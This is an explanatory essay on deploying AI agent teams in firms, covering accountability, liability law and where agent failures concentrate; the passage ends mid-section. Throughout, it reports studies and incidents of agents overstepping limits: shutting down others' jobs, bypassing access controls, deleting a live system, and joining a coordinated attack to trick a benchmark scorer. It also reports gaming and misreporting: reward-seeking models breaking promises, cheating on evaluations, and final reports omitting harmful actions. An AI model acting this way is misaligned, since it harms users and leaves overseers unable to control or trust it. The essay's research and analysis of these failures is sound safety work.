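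In the group orders, the user's request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent often checked out before reading it. Putting one lead agent in charge of checkout worked no better than rerunning the failed cases, which fixed 45.5% of them with Opus 5. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%. A lead agent can help when no agent is responsible for a task, but it doesn't help much if it acts before the information arrives.

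Groups of agents can also get better results by behaving worse. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Paliskara and colleagues used an AI model to judge consent and did not check its judgements against people's, so the counts are uncertain.

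A group of agents can fail even when none of them neglects anything. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between services, and the best division of their requests would have completed eight requests. With two of the models, groups completed more requests when each agent had a different random number in its instructions than when all nine had the same one. Copies of a model that see the same information tend to make the same choice, so a team may need deliberate variety to spread out its work.

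### One agent for the whole job

A firm could avoid many of these problems by giving the whole job to one capable agent. On both of Srinivasan and colleagues' programming tasks, the single agent had a higher average safety score than the team for all five models. A single agent may also perform nearly as well as a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent working through the roles in turn can match a team built from the same model, at lower cost. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), sampling several answers from a single agent often beat automatically designed teams for less than a tenth of the computing cost. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that teams' advantage shrinks as models improve.

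Whether to use one agent or a team depends on how much the parts of the job depend on each other. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same amount of computing. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits into fairly separate questions. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by up to 70.0%. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is only a rule of thumb, since the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in performance.

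The most obvious drawback of using one agent is time. If a program has eight parts that take an hour each, a single agent needs eight hours. Eight agents might need two, including an hour to divide the work and join the parts. A team can also explore more approaches. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 4.1's teams wrote proposals that scored much higher on business goals, though that may be easier to achieve with less scrupulous proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a more worrying gain in capability. OpenAI's agents became better at carrying out an attack because they shared exploits on a message board, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop it.

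A single agent also has no other agent to check its work. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only about fourfold in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. A second agent could question the first agent's definition of "leaving", although a copy of the same model may well share the misunderstanding.

Permissions are another reason to divide the work. One agent that does the data scientist's whole job needs all the access the job requires, whereas a team can restrict customer records to the agent that fetches them. If two companies are negotiating a contract, they can't sensibly share an agent that knows the worst terms each side would accept.

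Often nobody will be able to choose between one agent and many. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will increasingly meet in shared codebases and markets, where no single firm assigns roles. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train models for teamwork instead of relying on elaborate prompts. Such training could make coordination much better, but agents that share information well might still leave harm outside their assignments to others unless the training also rewards dealing with it.

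For a job like the data scientist's, a firm could combine the two approaches. Several agents could search the company's records for definitions of "leaving", while one agent kept the manager's original request, read the important records itself and made every decision about which accounts to count. That agent would also need to test the finished analysis and have permission to correct any part of it. The search would still be fast, and a searcher that noticed a trial account could report it to the agent deciding which accounts to count.

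## Who answers for an agent's work

If one agent makes every decision about which accounts to count, it is clear where a wrong decision came from, but less clear who answers for it. Suppose the report counts 4,000 free trials as lost customers, and the firm spends $200,000 on discounts to win back people who never paid. The director who approved the discounts might ask four questions, each reflecting a different meaning of accountability.

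| Meaning | The director's question | What an agent can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | Why did the report include free trials? | A log of its actions and a stated reason |
| Having authority to make it | Who was allowed to decide what "leaving" means? | Decisions within limits that somebody else sets |
| Bearing the consequences | Who loses money, a job or a reputation? | Nothing |
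| Compensating those harmed | Who pays back the $200,000? | Nothing of its own |

Explaining its work is the part of accountability an agent can do best. Its log may be more complete than any employee's memory, although the reasons an AI model gives don't always match what produced its answer. An agent can also have some authority, such as to approve refunds of up to $100, but the firm sets the limit and can withdraw that authority at any time.

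An agent has no salary, career or savings to lose. Its developer can train the next version to avoid the mistake, which serves one purpose of punishment but doesn't compensate the director. Garicano adds in Silicon Continent that a firm can't replace an AI "with fanfare to signal a reset", as it can when it replaces a disgraced manager.

### A report that an agent drafts and a person signs

In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. The loaded truck doesn't show how much each of them lifted, so either could slack off without anyone knowing. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this is one reason firms exist. In a firm, somebody monitors the team and keeps what is left after paying the others, which gives the monitor a reason to monitor well.

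A report that an agent drafts and a data scientist signs poses the same problem. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of drafts and the data scientist misses a tenth of these, 1% of the signed reports are wrong. All of these errors would disappear if either the agent made no mistakes or the data scientist caught every one, so no calculation can assign, say, 60% of the blame to the agent and 40% to the person. People may learn from the log that the agent chose to count the free trials and that the data scientist spent three minutes on the draft, but they still have to judge whether three minutes was too little.

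A signature settles in advance who answers for a report, but the signatory may still miss errors in it. For example, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte's Australian firm to review the computer system behind a scheme that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the A$440,000 review included three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgement.

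The Department of Finance (2025) later released a letter in which Deloitte described how this happened. The client had agreed to AI being used to analyse computer code. Near the end of the project, staff also used AI chat tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. These tools were not agents, and the models they ran on are now long out of date. Deloitte wrote that people had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

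Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive gave a less favourable account in an apology to the client, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm needs a better check if staff did the usual one and missed the errors, but if they didn't do it properly, it needs to find out why. In letters released by DEWR (2025), the client department also disputed Deloitte's claim to have told it the cause of the errors, writing that nobody had said they came from AI.

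Compensation was simpler. The department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000. The firm stood by its findings throughout. *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (Accounting Times, December 2025) cited a newspaper report that the responsible partner was retiring from the partnership. Greens senator Barbara Pocock objected that removing "one bad apple" wouldn't change the firm's culture, according to Media Dragon (2025).

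So people and a company supplied all four kinds of accountability, some of them reluctantly, but this had not stopped the errors from reaching the client. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic, found the errors. He knew his colleagues' work well enough to recognise that some of the titles were fake. A signature is a better safeguard when the person signing has this kind of knowledge.

A signatory also settles questions that the sales manager's request left open, such as whether to count free trials. Under the theory of residual decision rights, which Hart and Moore helped develop, whoever owns an asset has this authority over it. Here the owner is the firm, which delegates some of its authority to managers. It could also delegate some to an agent, but if the head of marketing disagreed about free trials, a person with authority would still have to settle the matter.

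### Whether better AI could take over the role

Garicano argues that holding residual decision rights is an institutional role, so AI won't acquire it simply by becoming more capable. He gives three requirements. The person who decides needs knowledge that colleagues keep to themselves because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. Others must be able to sue, fire or publicly blame that person. And the people who lose by the decision must see it as legitimate. Garicano thinks the real purpose of many meetings is to secure that legitimacy.

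He accepts that AI could "in principle" gain this standing. But human managers rely on company registries, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony, and these took centuries to build. Until AI has equivalents, he writes, "some human will have to hold the residual decision rights".

Garicano is right that accuracy alone doesn't make an agent answerable. Raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 99.9% doesn't give it any savings to pay for its mistakes. But his conclusion requires only that some human hold these rights, and that person could be far removed from the work. Companies already answer for much that no particular employee did.

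Air Canada had to answer for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that passengers could apply for the lower fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

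Moffatt received compensation although no person was doing the chatbot's job, and Rivers did not have to find out why the chatbot was wrong or which employee was to blame. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, so the case is a modest precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

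Insurance can similarly separate consequences from the job. Suppose an agent's unreviewed reports are wrong 0.5% of the time and each wrong report costs $1,000. The expected loss is $5 per report, so an insurer that added $2 for its own costs would charge $7. If having a person review each report costs $20, the firm would do better to buy insurance and skip the review. At an error rate of 5%, the same policy would cost $52 and the review would be cheaper, provided it caught most of the errors. More capable agents can therefore weaken the role Garicano describes by making the alternatives to a responsible person cheaper.

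An insurer can price this policy only if it knows how often the agent fails, and a new model has no track record. If a thousand insured firms use the same model and an update makes it miscount free trials, they could also all claim in the same month. An AI provider that guaranteed its agent's work would face the same risk. Neither the insurer nor the provider can settle the argument with the head of marketing, because they can compensate the firm for its losses but have no authority within it.

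Requiring a person's signature doesn't necessarily keep many people employed, though, because one person can sign for many agents. In one of Lijo's examples, checking a draft takes 12 minutes. At that rate, one signatory could check 200 reports in a 40-hour week. If data scientists used to finish two reports a week each, that would match the output of 100 of them. The need for a signature makes a job a strong bundle only if the signatory also has to do much of the work.

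The firm might not even pay the signatory to check carefully. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a firm that can see results but not effort. The following example applies their model to invented numbers. A correct report is worth $220 to the firm. A careful check costs the signatory effort worth $20 and always produces a correct report, while a quick check costs $10 and produces one 80% of the time. The firm pays only for correct reports, so the fee has to make the extra effort worthwhile:

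0.2 × fee ≥ $20 − $10

fee ≥ $50

The firm pays for careful checks because it keeps $170 per report that way. If it accepted quick checks, it would have to pay only $10 on average, but it would keep (0.8 × $220) − $10 = $166.

Suppose AI then cuts the cost of a quick check to $4 and of a careful one to $18. The careful check now costs the signatory $14 more than the quick one, which raises the fee needed to secure it to $70 and leaves the firm with $150. Quick checks leave the firm with $172, so it switches to them, although a fifth of its reports will now be wrong and careful checks would create $30 more value in total. The signatory used to gain $30 per report after the cost of effort and now gains nothing.

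This result assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for adequate work more than for excellent work. Fahn and colleagues cite evidence for this from writing and customer support. But a tool that traced every figure in a report to its source could reduce the effort needed for excellent checking more than for adequate checking.

### Blame without control

If the firm gave its signatory 2,000 reports a week instead of 200, each would get 72 seconds. There would still be a person to blame, but that person could do little to prevent mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

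One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

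American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish also criticises the US certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the hand-off itself causes a crash, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under those rules.

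Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer, but objects that responsibility stayed with the pilots while much of the control moved elsewhere. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, though blame may influence liability.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians saw a message that no dose had been delivered, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had months to find the cause before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians couldn't have noticed the fault. By this reasoning, the person who signs off on an agent's work is most likely to be blamed when a mistake becomes public suddenly and the evidence was somewhere in the log, even if nobody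 could have read the whole log.

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, is partly about whether an engineer was in this position. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro change a system that customers used. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* reports that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

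Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It called the report of a second event "entirely false". It argued that a role with the wrong permissions could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or without one.

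The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Somebody gave Kiro permissions that allowed it to delete the environment, and Kiro then chose to delete it. The outage required both, so it was joint output in Alchian and Demsetz's sense. Amazon is right that any tool could have misused those permissions. But to decide how widely to grant them, a firm also needs to know whether agents delete environments more often than engineers do. Neither account suggests that Kiro disregarded a limit, so the outage is poor evidence of misaligned behaviour.

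How much control the engineer had is harder to establish. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes Amazon as saying that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. A person who can set those limits has far more control than the pilots of Flight 447 had. But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80% of staff to use the tool every week and tracked whether they did. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS did not require peer review of the agents' changes until after the incidents.

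Amazon's response fits Elish's argument better than its explanation does. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which changes the system rather than correcting one user. In March 2026, after separate problems with its shopping site, Amazon went further and said that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact". It denied that AI had caused any of those problems, though Fortune (2026) notes that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor.

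### Liability law in the EU and the US

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes a corrected version of the text, which applies the directive to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could matter a great deal for agents because providers update them often.

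In the EU, manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. EUbusiness explains that a victim must always be able to claim from a business within the EU. Courts can presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. They can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. These rules should help a victim who can't tell which part of an agent failed.

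National parliaments have to write the directive into law by December 9. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished and five had made no publicly known progress. People generally can't use a directive to sue private companies until national law implements it, so victims in some countries may have to wait.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt or the firm that lost $200,000. They would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law, which the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves in place. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025. If a firm gives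 an agent overly broad permissions, as Amazon says happened with Kiro, the manufacturer can argue that the product had no defect.

In the United States, claims about agents rest mostly on state law about contracts, negligence and defective products. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can commit a firm to a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, though the software isn't answerable for the deal. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself in California by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, the argument that Rivers rejected in the Air Canada case. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

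For business customers, the contract with the AI provider often matters more than any of these laws, because these contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees paid over some period. If the firm in the example pays $1,000 a month for its agent and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most $12,000 from the provider of the $200,000 it spent on discounts, and it bears the rest itself, whichever employee signed the report.

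## Whether failures concentrate in the work between tasks

The agent in the earlier example could count accounts, but nobody had told it which ones to count, and the firm spent $200,000 on pointless discounts as a result. Kiro could likewise carry out a deletion, and the dispute about that outage is over who had let it delete a live system. Memorable cases like these suggest, but can't establish, that agents fail mainly in glue work and that people should therefore watch them most closely there. Glue work may account for many failures only because it makes up much of the work.

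### How to test the claim

Failures concentrate in glue work if its share of the failures is larger than its share of the work:

concentration = (glue work's share of failures) ÷ (glue work's share of the work)

A value of 1 means that glue work fails about as often as expected for its share of the work. A hypothetical firm might review a year of an agent's work and find 100 failures, 60 of them in glue work. To tell whether 60 is disproportionate, the firm also needs to know how much of the agent's work was glue work, which the list of failures doesn't show.

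| Glue work's share of the work | Concentration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | Glue work fails less often than the tasks |
| 60% | 1.0 | No difference |
| 25% | 2.4 | Failures concentrate in glue work |

Weighting the failures by harm can change the answer again. Suppose glue work is 25% of the work, each failure in it costs $100, and each failure in a task costs $500:

glue work's share of harm = (60 × $100) ÷ (60 × $100 + 40 × $500) = 23%

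This is slightly below its share of the work, so the concentration disappears. But if one of the 60 failures was the $200,000 mistake about free trials, glue work's share of the harm rises to 91%. Because one event can change the result this much, a firm would need a long record before it could trust a figure weighted by harm.

Unreliable and misaligned behaviour also need separate tests. Suppose 90 of the 100 failures were unreliable behaviour, 58 of them in glue work, and 10 were misaligned behaviour, two of them in glue work. The concentration is then 2.6 for unreliable behaviour and 0.8 for misaligned behaviour. A firm that knew only the combined figure of 2.4 might focus its safeguards against misaligned behaviour on glue work, even though most of that behaviour occurred elsewhere.

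The test also requires researchers to choose a unit of work, such as actions or hours. Asking the sales manager what "leaving" means takes an agent one action but may involve a day of waiting, so glue work could be a small share of the actions but a large share of the hours. Researchers also have to decide how to classify each failure. The mistake about free trials counts as missing context if it happened because nobody mentioned them, but as poor analysis if the agent should have looked into accounts that never paid. Researchers need to make both choices before they start counting, because choices made afterward could determine the result.

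### What incident counts can show

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) searched two public repositories of AI incidents for cases in which a deployed agent failed the people using or encountering it. They checked 950 candidates against news reports and other sources, kept 695, and derived 12 kinds of failure from those cases. One incident could involve several kinds.

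The most common type of failure was boundary violation, in which the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. It occurred in 261 incidents, or 38%. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. This looks like a failure of glue work, since the agent misjudged what it had permission to do. But the same category includes an image generator that was supposed to make a student's headshot look more professional and gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. That system failed at the task itself. We therefore can't add up the categories to get glue work's share of the failures. The repositories also don't include work that went well.

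Wang and colleagues also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 of them (65%), a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and in the other 242 the agent took the lead. Boundary violations made up 38% of both groups. Failures that became visible too late for anyone to stop them made up 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones. One would expect this when an agent does more between check-ins, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences. They warn that their counts describe the public record and do not measure how common each failure is. The smaller number of high-autonomy incidents does not show that more autonomous agents fail less, because low-autonomy systems have been around for longer.

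The collection is incomplete as well. When Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records that their search had passed over, 23 qualified, which implies they missed about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories. The study also defines agents broadly enough to include companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and the AI tools behind the Deloitte report. It leaves out failures that took place entirely among agents, where much of a team's coordination happens.

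Studies of agent teams often have the same gap. Cemri and colleagues attribute about a third of these teams' failures to coordination, but if the agents spent half their effort communicating, a third would be fewer than expected. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) identifies delegation as a central source of errors in simulated company workflows. In one case, an agent asked for the text of an article it was supposed to publish, but the process that should have supplied it had already ended. However, many of the benchmark's tasks explicitly require the agent to hand work to a colleague, which gives agents many chances to fail at delegation.

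How researchers select incidents can matter even more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, has 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 (41%) come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR picked those 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. If it had listed them all, its tests would have supplied at least 79% of the entries. We can't tell from either percentage whether agents misbehave more in tests than in ordinary work.

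### Experiments with pressure, hand-offs and errors

Experiments can avoid these problems by keeping the task the same and changing the circumstances. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models 210 simulated workplace tasks, each with an opportunity to do harm, such as leaking confidential files. Each model did every task under 16 organisational conditions, which varied how the agent's supervisor treated it, what its fellow agents encouraged and what its long-term memory contained. Each of these influences could favour caution, be neutral or favour unsafe behaviour.

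Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of runs with no negative influence and 60.1% of runs with two, but only 50.3% of runs with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third negative influence may add little pressure and may even conflict with the others, but they did not test this explanation. The next table shows how much each kind of failure increased, in percentage points, when a single influence changed from positive to negative.

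| Influence | Unauthorised disclosure | Destructive actions | Deficient work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 46.8 | 45.9 | 34.7 |
| Fellow agents | 21.4 | 47.5 | 34.1 |
| Memory | 36.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 |

All nine increases appeared in every model, although the models are no longer current. Agents' conduct is evidently very sensitive to the organisation around them. But Luo and colleagues built the pressure into the experiment. The negative supervisor asked for restricted material or told the agent to act before anyone had approved, and the negative colleagues recommended skipping approval. The experiment didn't measure how often agents meet such pressure at work, so we can't use it to estimate how often these failures occur. Even the 16.5% isn't an estimate of ordinary behaviour, because the researchers put a risk into every task.

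*Workerville* also doesn't compare glue work with other work. Agents in the neutral condition had supervisors and colleagues too, so the experiment compares good influences with bad ones. And some failures are hard to classify. An agent that sends a restricted file at its supervisor's request is obeying the person it works for but breaking a limit on the task.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) comes closer to isolating a hand-off. It tested agents with the same restriction, such as an instruction to stop until somebody approved, given either directly or in a message from an earlier stage of the work. Agents followed the restriction in all 120 runs when they received it directly. They broke it in 34% of runs when the message put a deadline or plan before the restriction, and also in 34% when the message left the approval for somebody later in the work to settle.

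If "you must stop" reached an agent as "somebody should check this at some point", the agent did not knowingly disregard a limit by going ahead, though it may look misaligned for doing something forbidden. The failure is an unreliable hand-off, and the firm should fix the message before it blames the agent. However, 34% is not the failure rate of ordinary hand-offs, because the researchers chose wordings that they expected to weaken the restriction.

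The evidence on exceptions comes much closer to testing whether failures concentrate there. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, with and without an ordinary error in the way. The error might be a missing file or a lack of permission to read it. In 65% of the 2,000 runs with an error, the agent did something the study classed as unsafe and of medium or high severity. Agents searched through unrelated files, emailed strangers and got round access controls.

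Jha and colleagues counted 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 steps in runs with errors and 0.41 per 1,000 in successful runs without them. At these rates, if 1% of an agent's steps came in runs with errors, those runs would contain 62% of its harmful steps. If only 0.1% did, they would contain 14%, which is still 140 times their share of the steps.

The exact ratio means little, because the grading model found only three unsafe behaviours, two of them minor, in 406 runs without errors. The agents in the main experiment are also out of date, and the researchers introduced the errors themselves. Still, the difference is so large that agents probably do behave unsafely more often when they can't do what they were told.

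Both unreliable and misaligned behaviour appeared in these runs. In an example of unreliability, one agent asked for a data file, received a web page instead, analysed the page as if it were the data and reported its findings as genuine. Another agent had no permission to read a file containing a secret, but eventually got the secret by another route and exposed other secrets along the way. Jha and colleagues call such behaviour accidental because the agent was trying to help, but it was also misaligned because the agent got around a clear limit on its access.

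The experiment consisted of a single small task, with no colleagues or handoffs. It therefore supports the claim that failures concentrate in exceptions, but provides no evidence that they concentrate in the rest of glue work.

### Misbehaviour inside well-defined tasks

Research on how models learn suggests that misaligned behaviour is not rare even where the task is clear and a program checks the result, so it probably doesn't come mainly from the unclear work between tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program that runs tests on the model's code) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The second tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

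Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished reward-seeking from caring what developers want by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader who rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped the two preferences. A model that cares what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader.

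The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a programming task they could complete by breaking the promise.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The models also followed the grader on trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use in code, and did so more as training went on. Missing context or a careless hand-off can't explain this, because the late version had access to what it had promised, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

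The study covers one training run of one old model, and Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks. They chose programming partly because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest where models get the most training, so they can't say whether it is weaker elsewhere. The increase was less clear on longer programming exercises than on short ones, but the models may have recalled the invented documents less often during the longer ones.

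Reward-seeking could still cause failures in glue work, though nobody has yet tested this. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeker's behaviour is least dependable where there is no grader or a poor one, and little glue work has a grader. An agent that has learned to produce reports that score well has no particular reason to ask about trial accounts if asking doesn't affect the score. In that case, training on well-defined tasks would cause harm in the work between them.

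Tests of finished models also find misbehaviour in well-defined tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks in its evaluations involved cheating.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick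 it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Each of these agents had a narrow task with a definite goal and an automatic score, so the incident is strong evidence that misaligned behaviour can occur without a messy job. But two details suggest that failures do concentrate in the work between tasks. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible by mistake, which is an exception. The attack also spread through coordination. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, although agents recognised that it was outside their assignment.

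METR can't confirm that impossible tasks caused the misbehaviour, because it studied only agents that had used the message board. To compare these agents with the rest, it would have needed to know how many agents had impossible tasks and how many of those behaved well. The investigation also didn't cover whether the incident fits a wider pattern.

Agents could not easily succeed by legitimate means with Jha and colleagues' blocked files, METR's hard tasks or the impossible benchmark tasks. Being stuck may therefore predict misaligned behaviour better than whether the work lies within a task or between tasks. An agent can get stuck on a programming problem as easily as on a colleague who doesn't reply. But this can't be the whole explanation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some agents went beyond their instructions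 even when they could have completed the task as intended.

### What follows for each part of glue work

The argument that failures concentrate is strongest for exceptions, and it covers both kinds of failure. A firm that has to choose where to look first should start with runs in which something blocked the agent, including runs blocked within an ordinary task, which a list of handoffs would miss.

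Coordination clearly adds failures of its own. Restrictions weaken in hand-offs, and diffusion of responsibility seems to explain most of the safety gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, though little of it on the news recommender. But a long project may involve hundreds of messages between agents, most of them harmless, and no study has compared failures per message with failures per step of ordinary work. *Workerville* and the Hugging Face attack show that other agents can draw an agent into misaligned behaviour it might have avoided alone, but not that most misaligned behaviour begins this way.

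Finding context mainly leads to unreliable behaviour, partly by definition, because an agent that never learned of a limit cannot disregard it. In *WorkWorlds*, agents scored lower when they had to find their own files, which fits this, though the scores come from one company. Finding context can also lead to misaligned behaviour when the agent looks in places it knows are off limits, such as the payroll records. Jha and colleagues' agents did much the same when a file was missing.

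The test hardly works for accountability. Answering for a report takes almost no time, so its share of the work is close to zero and a single failure would make the concentration very high. An agent can at least explain its actions, but Jha and colleagues found that final reports to the user left out 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours that agents carried out successfully.

Some failures need no special explanation, because rare mistakes spread evenly over a day of 20 duties are enough to spoil many days.

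### The missing records

To measure whether failures concentrate in the work between tasks, researchers need to know what agents were doing when nothing went wrong. They can't get this from incident repositories. Wang and colleagues found that the two they used don't even record how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had a chance to approve them, or whether the result could be undone.

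*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) offers a good way to code failures. It records the stage of the workflow, the ability involved, what went wrong and the main cause. Recording the cause matters because the same symptom can arise in different ways. For example, a request to another program may fail because the agent made a mistake or because the program was unavailable. Researchers would need to add how much harm the failure did and whether the agent knew about any limit it crossed.

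They would then have to apply the same codes to work that succeeded, though a random sample is enough. Suppose a firm codes 100 failures and 100 randomly chosen steps from its agents' logs, and finds that glue work makes up 60 of the failures and 25 of the steps. The concentration is 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.5. That would be good evidence that the firm's failures concentrate in glue work.

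Misaligned behaviour would take much longer to measure because it is rarer. If only ten of the failures involved misaligned behaviour and two of those occurred in glue work, the concentration would be 0.8, but the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.9. The firm couldn't tell whether misaligned behaviour was more or less common in glue work than elsewhere. To find out, it would have to combine its records with those of many other firms, and they would all have to agree on what counts as glue work.

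Failures in glue work are also harder to detect. A program that scores every attempt will expose some cheating, but the log won't show that an agent should have asked a colleague a question and didn't. If reviewers notice 90% of failures in tasks and 45% of failures in glue work, glue work will look half as failure-prone, relative to the tasks, as it really is. To correct for this, a firm would have to redo some jobs that appeared to go well, starting from the original request and with access to the people who knew about the trial accounts.

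## What human oversight should cover and how much it can catch

A firm has to decide how to supervise its agents long before it has records showing where they fail. Oversight means directing, checking, stopping and correcting an agent's work. For the report on why customers leave, the data scientist could approve each query before the agent runs it, read the finished report, recheck a few of the year's reports, or watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong. None of these covers all the glue work. For example, someone who approves queries one by one may never notice that the report answers the wrong question.

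### Matching oversight to the work

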